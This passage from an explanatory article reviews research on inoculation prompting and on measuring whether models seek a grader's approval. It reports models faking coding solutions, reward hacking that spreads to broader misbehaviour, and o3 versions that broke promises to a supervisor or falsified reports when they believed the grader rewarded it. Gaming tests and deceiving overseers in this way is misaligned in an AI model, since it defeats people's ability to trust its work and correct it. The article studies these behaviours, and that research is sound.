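The size of the training update supports the same conclusion. When a model chooses between two answers and gives the demonstrated one a probability p, a training step on that example raises the answer's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. If the demonstrated answer is a faked solution, and the model would fake one 5% of the time after an ordinary prompt, the increase is proportional to 0.95. If the added request raises that probability to 90%, the increase is proportional to 0.1, so the model learns little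 from an example it already expected.

One of the main findings of Wichers and colleagues is that the more strongly a request brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it protected against that behaviour when used in training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, none of the requests had any effect on the untrained model, so this measure could not predict which would work.

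They tested the method in four settings: fake solutions to programming problems, a misleading correlation in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and abusive replies in online debates. With a well-chosen request, the models showed less of the unwanted behaviour in all four and kept most of what they were supposed to learn. In the programming setting, two of the four requests produced a model that solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a fake solution. Unrelated requests worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and in use.

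The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In mathematics, a request to "behave as if" the user's solution were correct worked far better than one to "respond as if" it were.

The unwanted behaviour also remains in the model. A second paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examined models trained on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave much more widely. Models trained with a prompt describing them as malicious and evil rarely misbehaved by default. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour out, and even a prompt about writing insecure code did so to some degree. The training had tied the behaviour to a kind of prompt, so it helps only as long as users don't write similar prompts.

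In all four of their experiments, Wichers and colleagues trained the model to imitate fixed examples. For reinforcement learning, they propose letting the model answer the ordinary prompt and then training it on that answer as though the prompt had asked for the unwanted behaviour. Bad habits are a more serious problem there because they can spread. Ghosh cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat in production coding environments later misbehaved more broadly.

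*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among those showing that inoculation can partly prevent this spread by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, but adds that it can still generalise badly. The permission may also need to be in the prompt. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Jose and Stastny found in 2026 that training a model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to hack.

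Inoculation also does not discourage the proxy goal of doing whatever scores well. When the prompt requests a fake solution and the grader rewards it, a model with that goal and a model that does what it is asked will both fake the solution, so training does not favor the second.

### Beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to tell those two models apart in the July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. The two models behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the tested model believed about the grader.

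They avoided doing this in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or treat it as a test. In one transcript they quote, a model chose what users wanted because it reckoned that graders would reward that choice. Instead, they trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred style A and OpenAI's leadership style B. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

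gap = share choosing A when the grader prefers A − share choosing A when the grader prefers B

Teaching the model the grader's and the users' preferences together matters because a model taught only the grader's might infer that users want the same thing, and follow the grader in order to help them.

The styles were harmless coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but was less reliable for the model that pleased users.

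They then tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew during training. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets and uncertain in the other two. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed little, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

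Another experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

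The late version usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty. When it believed that only the leadership valued honesty, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. The results were similar on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to reward-hack. For the open model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

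The o3 versions are unreleased stages of one model, and the attempt to find the same trend in Olmo 3 failed, so the result may not generalize. Still, it complicates the experiments with added sentences, because "Reporting such a conflict is an acceptable outcome" is both an instruction and a hint about how somebody will score the work. A model that aims to do what its user wants and a model that aims for a high score would both leave the bad test alone. Running Ozer and Nti's tasks on pairs of model copies with opposite beliefs about the grader would help distinguish the two.
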